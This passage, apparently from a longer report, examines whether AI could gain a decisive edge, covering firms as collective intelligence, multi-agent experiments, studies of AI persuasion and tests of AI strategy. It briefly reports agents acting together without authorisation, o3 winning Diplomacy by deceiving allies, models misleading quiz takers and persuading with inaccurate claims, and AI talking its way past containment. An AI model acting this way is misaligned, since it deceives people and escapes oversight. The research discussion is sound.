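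The national IQ figures are weak evidence. Many come from collections by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who put the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africa below 70. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the published studies using explicit inclusion rules. They arrived at an average of about 82, and still doubted that Western tests measured the same thing there as in the West. The anthropologist Rebecca Sear argued in 2022 that such datasets are too poor to use, partly because some national averages come from tiny and unrepresentative samples.

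Even perfect figures wouldn't show whether higher test scores make countries richer or wealth raises scores. Rich countries have better schools and healthier children, and both raise test scores. Muthukrishna and Henrich think a society's collective brain makes its members better at such tests, which would help explain why scores rose so much during the twentieth century. The comparison of nations is therefore consistent with Jones's view but is only weak evidence for it.

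### Are firms already superintelligent?

The economist Glen Weyl says in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that the world already has superintelligences. He counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they can do things that no human can do alone. One of his examples is *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continual small improvements, which companies adopted after the Second World War.

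Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A mind running ten thousand times as fast as a person's could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or group across very general domains.
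- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

No existing firm is a collective superintelligence, because a collective superintelligence must by definition outperform every existing group. The educational website AISafety.info calls corporations strong examples of collective intelligence, as long as the work can be divided into many pieces that one person can handle. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

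Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has a simple way to see how slowly numbers help with problems that don't divide. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The group asks everyone for an idea and uses the best one. On average, the best idea scores:

| People asked | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
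| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | about 228 |

(Miles reads lower values off his own simulation, about 135 for a thousand people, which would fit a standard deviation roughly half as large, but the curve flattens in the same way.) Going from a thousand people to everyone on Earth adds about as much as going from one person to a thousand. This calculation favors the group because it assumes that people's ideas are independent and that somebody can tell which is best.

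In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against the World, a team anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to vote on each move, with advice from a few strong young players. One of these, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, did much to organise the analysis, and the World played far better than its average member could have. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He had also been reading the team's public discussion, an advantage a company's rivals don't normally have.

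The World did better in 2025, when about 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw on Chess.com. That game used a shuffled starting position, and some of the voters may have consulted a chess program. The two games suggest that a well-organised crowd can get close to the best individual at a task like this, but the crowd played no better than a human could in either game.

Miles thinks this is because a group can only use ideas that its decision-makers recognise as good. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it helped the program win. A committee of Go players would probably have voted that move down if a member had suggested it. Companies are also slow to react, however much work they get through, because information has to pass through people. Miles thinks this is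 partly why governments can control them. Overall, he thinks firms are superintelligent in some ways and below human level in others.

Grace uses firms to challenge the case for AI risk. She replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument. Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from what people want, and corporations can do things far beyond any individual. By the same logic, they should end up controlling the future, yet most people regard them as a manageable problem. So the argument must depend on some difference between corporations and AI, and Grace wants its supporters to name it.

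Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has replied that humans don't combine into superintelligent corporations. If they did, he would want someone to give those corporations good values too. The chess games and Miles's table support his claim for work that is hard to divide, but less so for engineering, where firms routinely build things that no individual could. No single person, for example, knows how to make all of an airliner's millions of parts.

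### Many copies of one AI

An AI firm could combine its workers in ways that a human company can't. Dwarkesh Patel, drawing on Jones, expects automated firms to out-compete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than expecting a single AI to out-think the world. He explains how in *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast, January 2025). A human firm spends years finding and training good people. An AI firm could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that works well together. An AI version of Google could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive. That executive could learn from everything the copies saw, whereas a human one gets filtered reports.

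Such a firm could also copy itself. The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who can't be copied. Patel thinks AI firms would escape this limit and so would evolve much faster. He expects markets to remain necessary, because a very large firm's internal plans can diverge from what customers want. He gives himself a 25 percent chance of being roughly right about all this.

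In Henrich's formula, α is zero for a copied AI, because it passes on its skill perfectly and nothing decays. But identical copies that do the same work will tend to make the same choices, so β is also close to zero and the size of the group hardly matters. A million copies would need different experiences, or some deliberate variety, to discover more than a single copy would. Patel's central AI is meant to learn from copies that have done different jobs, which would supply some of that variety.

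One reader of Patel's post accepted his picture but didn't find it comforting, because AI systems can communicate far more easily with one another than with people. So far, experiments with teams of AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions towards a goal) suggest that easy communication doesn't ensure good coordination.

The most systematic comparison of single AI agents and teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team, giving single agents and teams similar computing budgets. On a financial analysis task, where agents could research different questions separately, a team with a coordinator did 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than one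 agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Errors spread much further when agents worked without a coordinator to check them. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, adding others tended to help little or do harm.

Anthropic reported a similar gain in June 2025 on research tasks such as finding the board members of many companies. A lead agent that assigned searches to several assistants scored 90 percent higher than a single agent on the company's own test. Much of the gain probably came from extra computing, since the group of agents used about fifteen times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat.

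Programming work is harder to divide among agents. *CooperBench* (2026), by Arpandeep Khatua and colleagues, gave two agents different features to add to the same program. Pairs succeeded about 30 percent less often than one agent doing both jobs. They sent each other vague or badly timed messages, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partner was doing. These failures suggest that the agents' social skills were the bottleneck.

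Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini got better results in February 2026 with sixteen agents, which wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) of about 100,000 lines. The agents worked well while they had hundreds of separate tests to pass. When only compiling the Linux operating system remained, all sixteen ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. They made progress again after Carlini split the job so that each agent worked on different bugs.

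All these experiments used models from 2025 or early 2026, and later models may coordinate much better. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of AI agents had acted together without authorisation.

### Can ordinary members make a superintelligent group?

In the test case, every copy is a superb engineer but only a professional-level negotiator and planner, so a thousand copies would be far more productive than one in the laboratory. In dealing with people, the gain depends on how much of the work the copies can divide among themselves. Before a negotiation, one copy could study the other side's accounts, another could read everything its chief negotiator had ever said in public, and a third could play her in practice sessions. The copy that negotiates would still have only professional-level skill, but it would be extremely well prepared,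 and by the next morning all the others could know what it had learned.

Planning would improve in a similar way, up to a similar limit. The group could draft a thousand plans and research each of them, but it would still need a member who could tell the best plan from the plausible ones. It would often beat a lone human, just as a supermarket chain beats a corner shop even if its managers are no cleverer than the shopkeeper. Winning this way wouldn't count as a strategic advantage under the definition that compares players with equal resources.

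A group can be smart even if none of its members has an advantage over an individual human, and human science is the best evidence of this. It is harder to say whether such a group could be a collective superintelligence, because it would have to be compared with the best existing groups, which also have specialists, records and thousands of professionals. A thousand AI copies with ordinary social skills would be socially comparable to a medium-sized firm. A hundred million copies that learned from one another every night and had a reliable way to keep their ideas different could plausibly exceed any organisation people have built, even though each copy would still sometimes lose an argument.

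## Experiments on AI persuasion

The superintelligence in the test case persuades no better than a skilled person, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a 2023 post that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). If he was right, the test case is a poor guide to the systems people will have to deal with. To check part of this prediction, researchers have a chatbot and a person each try to change the minds of similar people, and measure which one changes them more.

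### Chatbots against ordinary people

Early experiments set chatbots against people with no special skill at persuading. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had participants debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about the participants, the odds that they came to agree more with their opponent were 81.7 percent higher than with a human opponent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the people who debated a human had moved towards their opponent (odds of 1), about 65 percent would have done so with GPT-4 (odds of 1.817). Without the personal information, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be due to chance.

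The humans in that experiment earned nothing extra for winning, so they may not have tried very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both the quiz takers and the human persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader chatted with them and tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

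| Persuader was pushing | Quiz takers agreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Quiz takers agreed with a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Many quiz takers would have picked the right answer anyway, so any lead in the first row could only be small. The second row is more worrying, because those quiz takers lost money by listening. But Claude, a model made by Anthropic, became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable.

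Not every early study found a lead. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, including the two just described, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between the models and the humans was practically zero (0.02 standard deviations), but results varied widely between studies. Four of the seven used single written messages instead of conversations, and three of those four used models from the GPT-3 family, which was already old by 2025.

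Later that year, a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. The University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and others conducted it (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*). Simon (2026) summarises the results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. More than 42,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about several hundred political issues, and their views moved by around 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale. A conversation moved people 41 to 52 percent more than a single fixed message did.

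Bigger models were more persuasive, but post-training and prompting mattered more than size or were at least as easy to change. Post-training is the extra training a developer gives a model after building it, and the prompting consisted of telling the model to fill its answers with information. Tailoring arguments to the individual had little effect, which casts some doubt on the importance of personal information in the GPT-4 debates. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so developers can make a model more persuasive without making it better informed.

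### Champions, canvassers and a tournament

The test case concerns skilled people, so beating crowd workers is only weak evidence about it. The best evidence on skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

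In the first three experiments, each participant read a position on British policy and rated their agreement from 0 to 100, averaged across three questions. A website then paired them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The two typed messages to each other, usually for about 14 minutes, and then the participant rated the position again. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and the researchers told all of them to persuade by providing information.

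As a control, some participants instead chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, because people's answers can drift when they answer the same questions twice. Suppose average agreement goes from 40 to 54 after a persuasive chat, and from 40 to 41 after a neutral one. The persuasive effect is then 54 − 41 = 13 points, which is about what the AI actually achieved.

Hackenburg and colleagues went to a lot of trouble to find people who might do better:

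| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
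| Coached debaters | 43 | another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and only about the top tenth went on to face the AI. Every elite debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote and could win up to £1,000.

For the coaching, the researchers invited the debaters back. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts in them. Their results improved by only 1 point, which could be chance. (The table compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, where it did slightly better than its average. On the same basis, the AI's lead over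 the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.)

The AI's lead of 4 or 5 points on a 100-point scale is about half as large as the debaters' whole effect. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

An average could hide a few exceptional individuals, but none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4 points below the AI. The statistical method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, so it may understate the effect of an exceptional persuader who had only about twenty conversations. Without that adjustment, a few people scored above the AI, but fewer than luck alone would produce.

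Current AI systems therefore have a persuasive advantage over skilled people, as defined for the test case, at least in typed chats about policy between strangers. This makes a machine with superhuman scientific ability and only human-level persuasion seem less likely. It doesn't rule one out, because the advantage turned out to have a fairly mundane source.

### The AI at human speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. Over six exchanges, that comes to roughly 320 words from a debater and 1,760 from the AI.

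To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI that had to write like a person. They held back each of its messages for about 92 seconds and told it how many words to use. The delay was easy to impose, but the models kept missing the word count, some writing too much and others too little. So every day the researchers worked out a new target that would bring the average right by the end:

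new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

- E is the average length they wanted, 51 words.
- p is the share of the planned conversations they had already collected.
- M is the average length of the AI's messages so far.

For example, if the AI had averaged 60 words over the first 40 percent of the conversations, the new target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. In the end, the slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

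The slow AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points. In the same experiment, the same models did 4.2 points better at full speed. Conversation length doesn't explain this, since people exchanged about as many messages with the slow AI as with the fast one.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words persuade people because they add facts. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The full-speed AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and machine, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell less.

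The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. A confident tone, which Liu and colleagues suspected was behind their results, doesn't seem to explain these, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, so they must have ended up making fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as the debaters. The debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they were better at choosing the one that would matter to the person they were talking to, but nobody has tested this. Stories and careful listening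 don't obviously explain the difference either, since the conversations in which human persuaders said they relied on such things were no more persuasive than the rest.

### Does an advantage in volume count as being smarter?

Someone who says no can point to the tie between the machine and a well-prepared champion when both had the same number of words and the same time to write them. If one of two equally good barristers has ten assistants passing her notes, she will probably win, but people would credit the assistants and not her intellect. *This House Debates AI* (2026) reports a separate comparison that fits this view. A language model competed against human experts in Oxford-style debates, in which the sides take turns making speeches. Judges who didn't know which speaker was the model gave it 51.2 percent of its debates, and it came sixth out of 21. It scored higher than the humans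 on qualities such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

Someone who says yes can point out that typing was the smallest part of what the AI did. Each reply had to answer what the other person had just said, with five or six relevant facts, in under a second. A debater who could type instantly would still have to know those facts and think of them. We normally count this kind of quick thinking as cleverness in people. Intelligence tests have time limits, speed is one of the ten abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, and people would call a dinner guest brilliant if they could reply to any remark with 300 well-organised words. Bostrom also counts speed alone as one route to superintelligence.

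The two sides agree about what happened but disagree about whether speed belongs to the mind or to its circumstances. The same problem came up in deciding what a fair start would be for a machine. The yes side has the stronger case when the fast AI is judged as a whole, insofar as nobody can separate it from its speed in practice. The no side is right that the experiment found no sign of deeper insight into people, which is what most people have in mind when they imagine a machine that can talk anyone into anything.

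The slowed AI is also the closest thing yet to the social half of the test case, since it persuades as well as a skilled person and no better. Hackenburg and colleagues gave it a persuasive advantage over everyone they had recruited just by removing the limits on its speed. A description of the test case therefore needs to include how fast the system writes. In principle, an engineer could keep such a system at a human level of persuasion with a timer and a word limit, but its owner would have little reason to agree.

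The AI's advantage might shrink in speech, because people talk faster than they type. At roughly 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. An AI couldn't usefully speak its 294 words much faster than a person would, because the listener has to follow them. The difference in volume might therefore mostly disappear face to face or over the phone. That might not matter much, though, if people find a patient, fluent voice more persuasive than text. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only typed conversation and leave speech to future research.

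Even in text, a human team could close some of the gap. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop anyone from using AI-generated answers, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff could type while they waited and paste in paragraphs they had prepared in advance.

### A pound for charity

The fourth experiment used money, because participants give up nothing when they move a slider on a screen. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Hackenburg and colleagues paid them £140 an hour. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

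Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well outside the margin of error. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and its donors gave more.

Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can smile, show a photograph and make it slightly awkward to walk away. They can't do any of this in a typed chat. The result is therefore good evidence that a charity could replace canvassers with an AI in typed chats, but weaker evidence about whether an AI or a canvasser would raise more in person.

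### After the chat ends

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their views on policy, the effect of a 15-minute conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

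Other studies found that the effect faded more slowly, though they covered shorter periods. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half of the effect remained after a month in a British experiment and about a third in an American one. None of these experiments followed people through months of repeated conversation. An AI that talked to the same person every week might sustain or strengthen the effect, or the person might tire of the AI, as the quiz takers did.

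The experiments also provide little evidence about people who are on their guard. Knowing that the persuader is a machine doesn't seem to make people much harder to persuade. Participants in the election experiments that Vanguard describes knew they were talking to an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But those people had no reason to think the machine meant them harm. A bank clerk trained to deal with fraud, or an engineer responsible for containing an AI system, is already suspicious and may have orders not to negotiate. The nearest evidence is the quiz, in which the AI became less persuasive as people learned that it might mislead them.

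Everyone in these studies had also agreed to take part. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" because the subjects had already volunteered their attention. Political campaigns have to reach voters who mostly want to be left alone.

### What happens in real elections

Before recent elections, researchers had people talk to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shift was up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of the studies, told the news agency AFP that about one person in 25 changed their voting intention in the United States, and about one in ten in the other two countries. He added that stating an intention is not the same as voting that way.

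Real campaigns achieve far less than this. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, letters and advertisements in American elections. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds months before the vote, but the change had faded by election day. By then most voters have a party, have heard the arguments, and will soon hear the other side's reply.

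Conversation can be more persuasive when the subject isn't a choice between parties. In a 2016 experiment, Broockman and Kalla found that a ten-minute talk on the doorstep reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. So canvassing can work, and its weak results in general elections may be due as much to the nature of elections as to the canvassers.

The American midterms of November 2026 were the first big test with persuasive chatbots widely available, and Tadepalli found no visible effect. A few campaigns used chatbots to text with voters, and one reported that only 1.7 percent of the people it targeted replied. Such a low reply rate limits how many votes a more persuasive texter can add. At that rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 voters gets 1,700 replies. If one in 25 of those people changes sides, as in the American experiment, the campaign gains 68 votes.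 With human texters who are half as persuasive, it would gain 34, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is less convincing. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. But these were advertisements, and what worked in the experiments was conversation. Polls also miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily mask a small AI effect.

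Simon agrees that attention is a bottleneck. He thinks being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign but not revolutionary.

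Still, the bottleneck applies to strangers who interrupt people, and hundreds of millions of people now choose to open a conversation with a chatbot every week. A chatbot that nudged its own users would already have their attention and, often, their trust. Also, someone who wants a password, a signature or a contract needs to persuade only one person who can provide it, and average effects across an electorate are a poor guide to whether that would succeed.

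### Acting against one's own interest

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can perform in some activities, naming forecasting and persuasion, and that humans are already close to that limit. The results above might seem to refute their prediction about persuasion.

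The last few words rule out most of the evidence. People sacrifice nothing by changing their opinion about a policy. Those who give away part of a £1 bonus do lose money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar evaluation, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies to donations to Save the Children. Someone who gives 40 pence to a good cause after a pleasant conversation hasn't obviously acted against their interest, and may be glad they did it.

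The quiz comes closer to testing the prediction, because people who accepted a wrong answer lost money. But the human persuaders were ordinary crowd workers, whereas the prediction is about trained ones. The quiz takers were also trying to act in their own interest and were mistaken about how to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make clear whether tricking someone counts. If it does, the prediction covers fraud, which is the more realistic danger, and Claude's ten-point lead in misleading people is early evidence against the prediction. If it doesn't, the prediction covers only persuading people to do things they know are bad for them, which no experiment discussed here has tried to measure.

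Strictly speaking, nobody has tested the prediction, but the evidence counts against the reasoning behind it. If human persuaders were near the limit of what is possible, world-champion debaters with weeks of notice, paid research and special coaching should have been very hard to beat, yet the AI moved people about 40 percent further than they did. In Grace's terms, there is headroom above the best human performance, at least in typed conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that speed makes little difference to most tasks, but it seems to explain nearly all of the AI's advantage here.

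They write that it is unclear how much slack to allow for minor human limitations, and mention "limited patience" as one that affects persuasion. Slow typing could reasonably count as another, in which case the tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters is roughly what they would expect. Their prediction also allows the humans to work in teams and use simple automated tools, but the debaters worked alone and couldn't copy and paste. However, if the slack covers every advantage that comes from speed and stamina, the prediction applies only to an AI that nobody would build, because real ones are fast and never get tired.

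A fairer test would have professional persuaders, such as salespeople or negotiators, compete with an AI to sell something that the buyer would be better off without. The humans would work in pairs with a searchable file of prepared text. Buyers would have to risk enough money for losing it to hurt, though the researchers would return it afterwards. Half of the buyers would be warned that the seller was not on their side. If the AI still clearly won among the warned buyers, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the part of persuasion that matters most for safety. A tie would support them, and would make the social half of the test case look much more realistic than it does in experiments based on chats about government policy.

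## Tests of AI strategy and forecasting

Chatbots have already overtaken skilled persuaders in typed conversation, so a superintelligence that plans no better than a skilled person may be more realistic than one that persuades no better. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that an AI would have much more of an edge as an engineer than as a chief executive. They accept that machines will far surpass today's humans in many fields, but doubt that this includes long-range planning for companies and countries, which they call "three-dimensional chess".

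### The engineer and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman divide work by its horizon. A bridge design has a short horizon in their sense, even if the bridge stands for a century, because engineers can test the design before construction. A company's ten-year strategy has a long horizon because nobody can be confident it is good until the company has tried it.

They also think most people overlook the fair comparison, which is between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and a firm that consists entirely of AI, because humans will have AI tools too. In their view, an AI with long-term goals could take control only if it beat people who had the best short-horizon AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, go further and say that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people using AI.

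An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to win market share, and a human could follow the reasoning and disagree. An AI chief executive with superhuman plans would be more like a chess program that gives up its queen after calculating more moves and countermoves than any person can check. The board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to that, and they think the world is too unpredictable for such plans to be much use.

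Another of their premises is that systems are harder to train on longer tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and gets a reward at the end if they work. If every step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000, so the system would hardly ever get a reward to learn from on the longer task. This point was stronger in 2022, when reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games. Developers have since used it on language models that write software, though software is much easier to test along the way than a company's strategy.

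Barak and Edelman point out that doctors outscored politicians and chief executives in Dal Bó and colleagues' Swedish data, which suggests to them that long-horizon jobs reward quick thinking less. But in the same data, the average score rose with company size, from 5.8 for heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 for those with 25 to 249 and 6.7 for those with 250 or more. By their reasoning, the scores should not rise, because the head of a large company presumably has to plan further ahead and for more people.

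Two readers objected in comments under the essay. One pointed out that an AI needs only one brilliant long-range plan, so showing that such plans usually fail isn't enough. That is true, although the AI would also have to distinguish that plan from the many that only looked brilliant. The other reader was surprised to see science described as short-term work and gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it long before anyone knew whether the outline would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. Many companies, by contrast, plan for the next quarter. If this reader is right, an AI that is far better than people at science must already be good at some long-range planning, which makes the test case harder to imagine.

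Barak and Edelman themselves raise a further difficulty in a footnote about chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after DeepMind's AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human had nothing left to add. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess but consider it unusual because it depends so heavily on fast calculation.

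### How far ahead anyone can see

Barak and Edelman's central claim is that no one could do much better than the best humans at long-range planning, because small errors in a chaotic system grow until even an excellent forecast is no better than a rule of thumb.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If *e* is the error in today's measurements and *L* is the error at which the forecast becomes useless, the forecast lasts for

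days = 2 × log₂(L / e)

Here log₂ counts how many doublings it takes to get from *e* to *L*. If *L* is a thousand times *e*, that is about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the forecast lasts about 20 days. If the instruments become a thousand times better, the error has to double about ten more times, so the forecast lasts about 40 days. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only about 20 days, so instruments a million times better than the originals give a forecast of about 60 days.

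The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Forecasts become random after about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

Politics and business may not be like the weather. The same article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of "superforecasters", the people with the best records in large forecasting tournaments. Forecasting 300 days ahead, they could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. So regular forecasters were far from the limit of predictability, but the study doesn't show how close the superforecasters were to it.

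A planner can often get around even a strict limit on prediction by reacting to events. Nobody can predict where a broom balanced upright on a palm will be in a minute, but with practice people can keep one upright that long by watching it and moving their hand. In the example above, a planner who measures again and corrects course every day has to deal with errors that have grown by only about 41 percent since the last correction, whether the project takes a month or ten years. A small advantage at each correction can also add up. A firm that grows 1 percent a month faster than a rival that starts at the same size will be 3.3 times as large as the rival after ten years, without having predicted anything beyond the next month.

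This reply seems right as an argument against elaborate plans, but it has limits. Some decisions, such as a merger or the start of a war, can't be corrected, and others give no feedback until it is too late to be useful. If opponents also correct as they go, the advantage shifts from the side that predicts furthest ahead to the side that reacts fastest and best, and an AI would clearly be faster.

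### Games and simulated crises

The board game Diplomacy was the first well-known test of an AI that had to both negotiate and plan. Seven players make private deals and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so anyone can break a promise. In 2022, Meta entered its program Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people who didn't know it was a machine. Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, about twice its opponents' 12.4 percent, and it finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

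Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen more games to find out why Cicero did so well (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). They found that it consistently outplayed people through its moves but was relatively poor at deceiving and persuading them. A system can therefore have a strategic advantage over people in a negotiation game without being more persuasive than they are. But a Diplomacy board has only 75 regions, and a planning program could search through likely moves in a way nobody can for a real economy.

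More recent tests use general language models, and most have no human players. In 2025 the media company Every had models play Diplomacy against one another, and OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving its allies. The same year, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents whose instructions were written by human contestants. Warm agents did better overall, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. These results can help people choose a model or write its instructions, but they can't show a strategic advantage over humans because the models played only against each other.

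Simulated crises have more serious subjects but vaguer scoring. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. The exercise had no winner, so it can't show who played better. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play 21 nuclear crises against each other, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known deadline. That difference matters to anyone considering asking a model for military advice, but it is evidence about the model's tendency to escalate more than about its strategic skill.

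### Running a business

Business performance is easier to score because companies make or lose money. In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge had GPT-4o run a simulated car company and compared it with 344 students and bank executives. GPT-4o beat the best of them on most measures, but the simulated board fired it sooner because it coped badly with sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand. This is roughly what Barak and Edelman would expect, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

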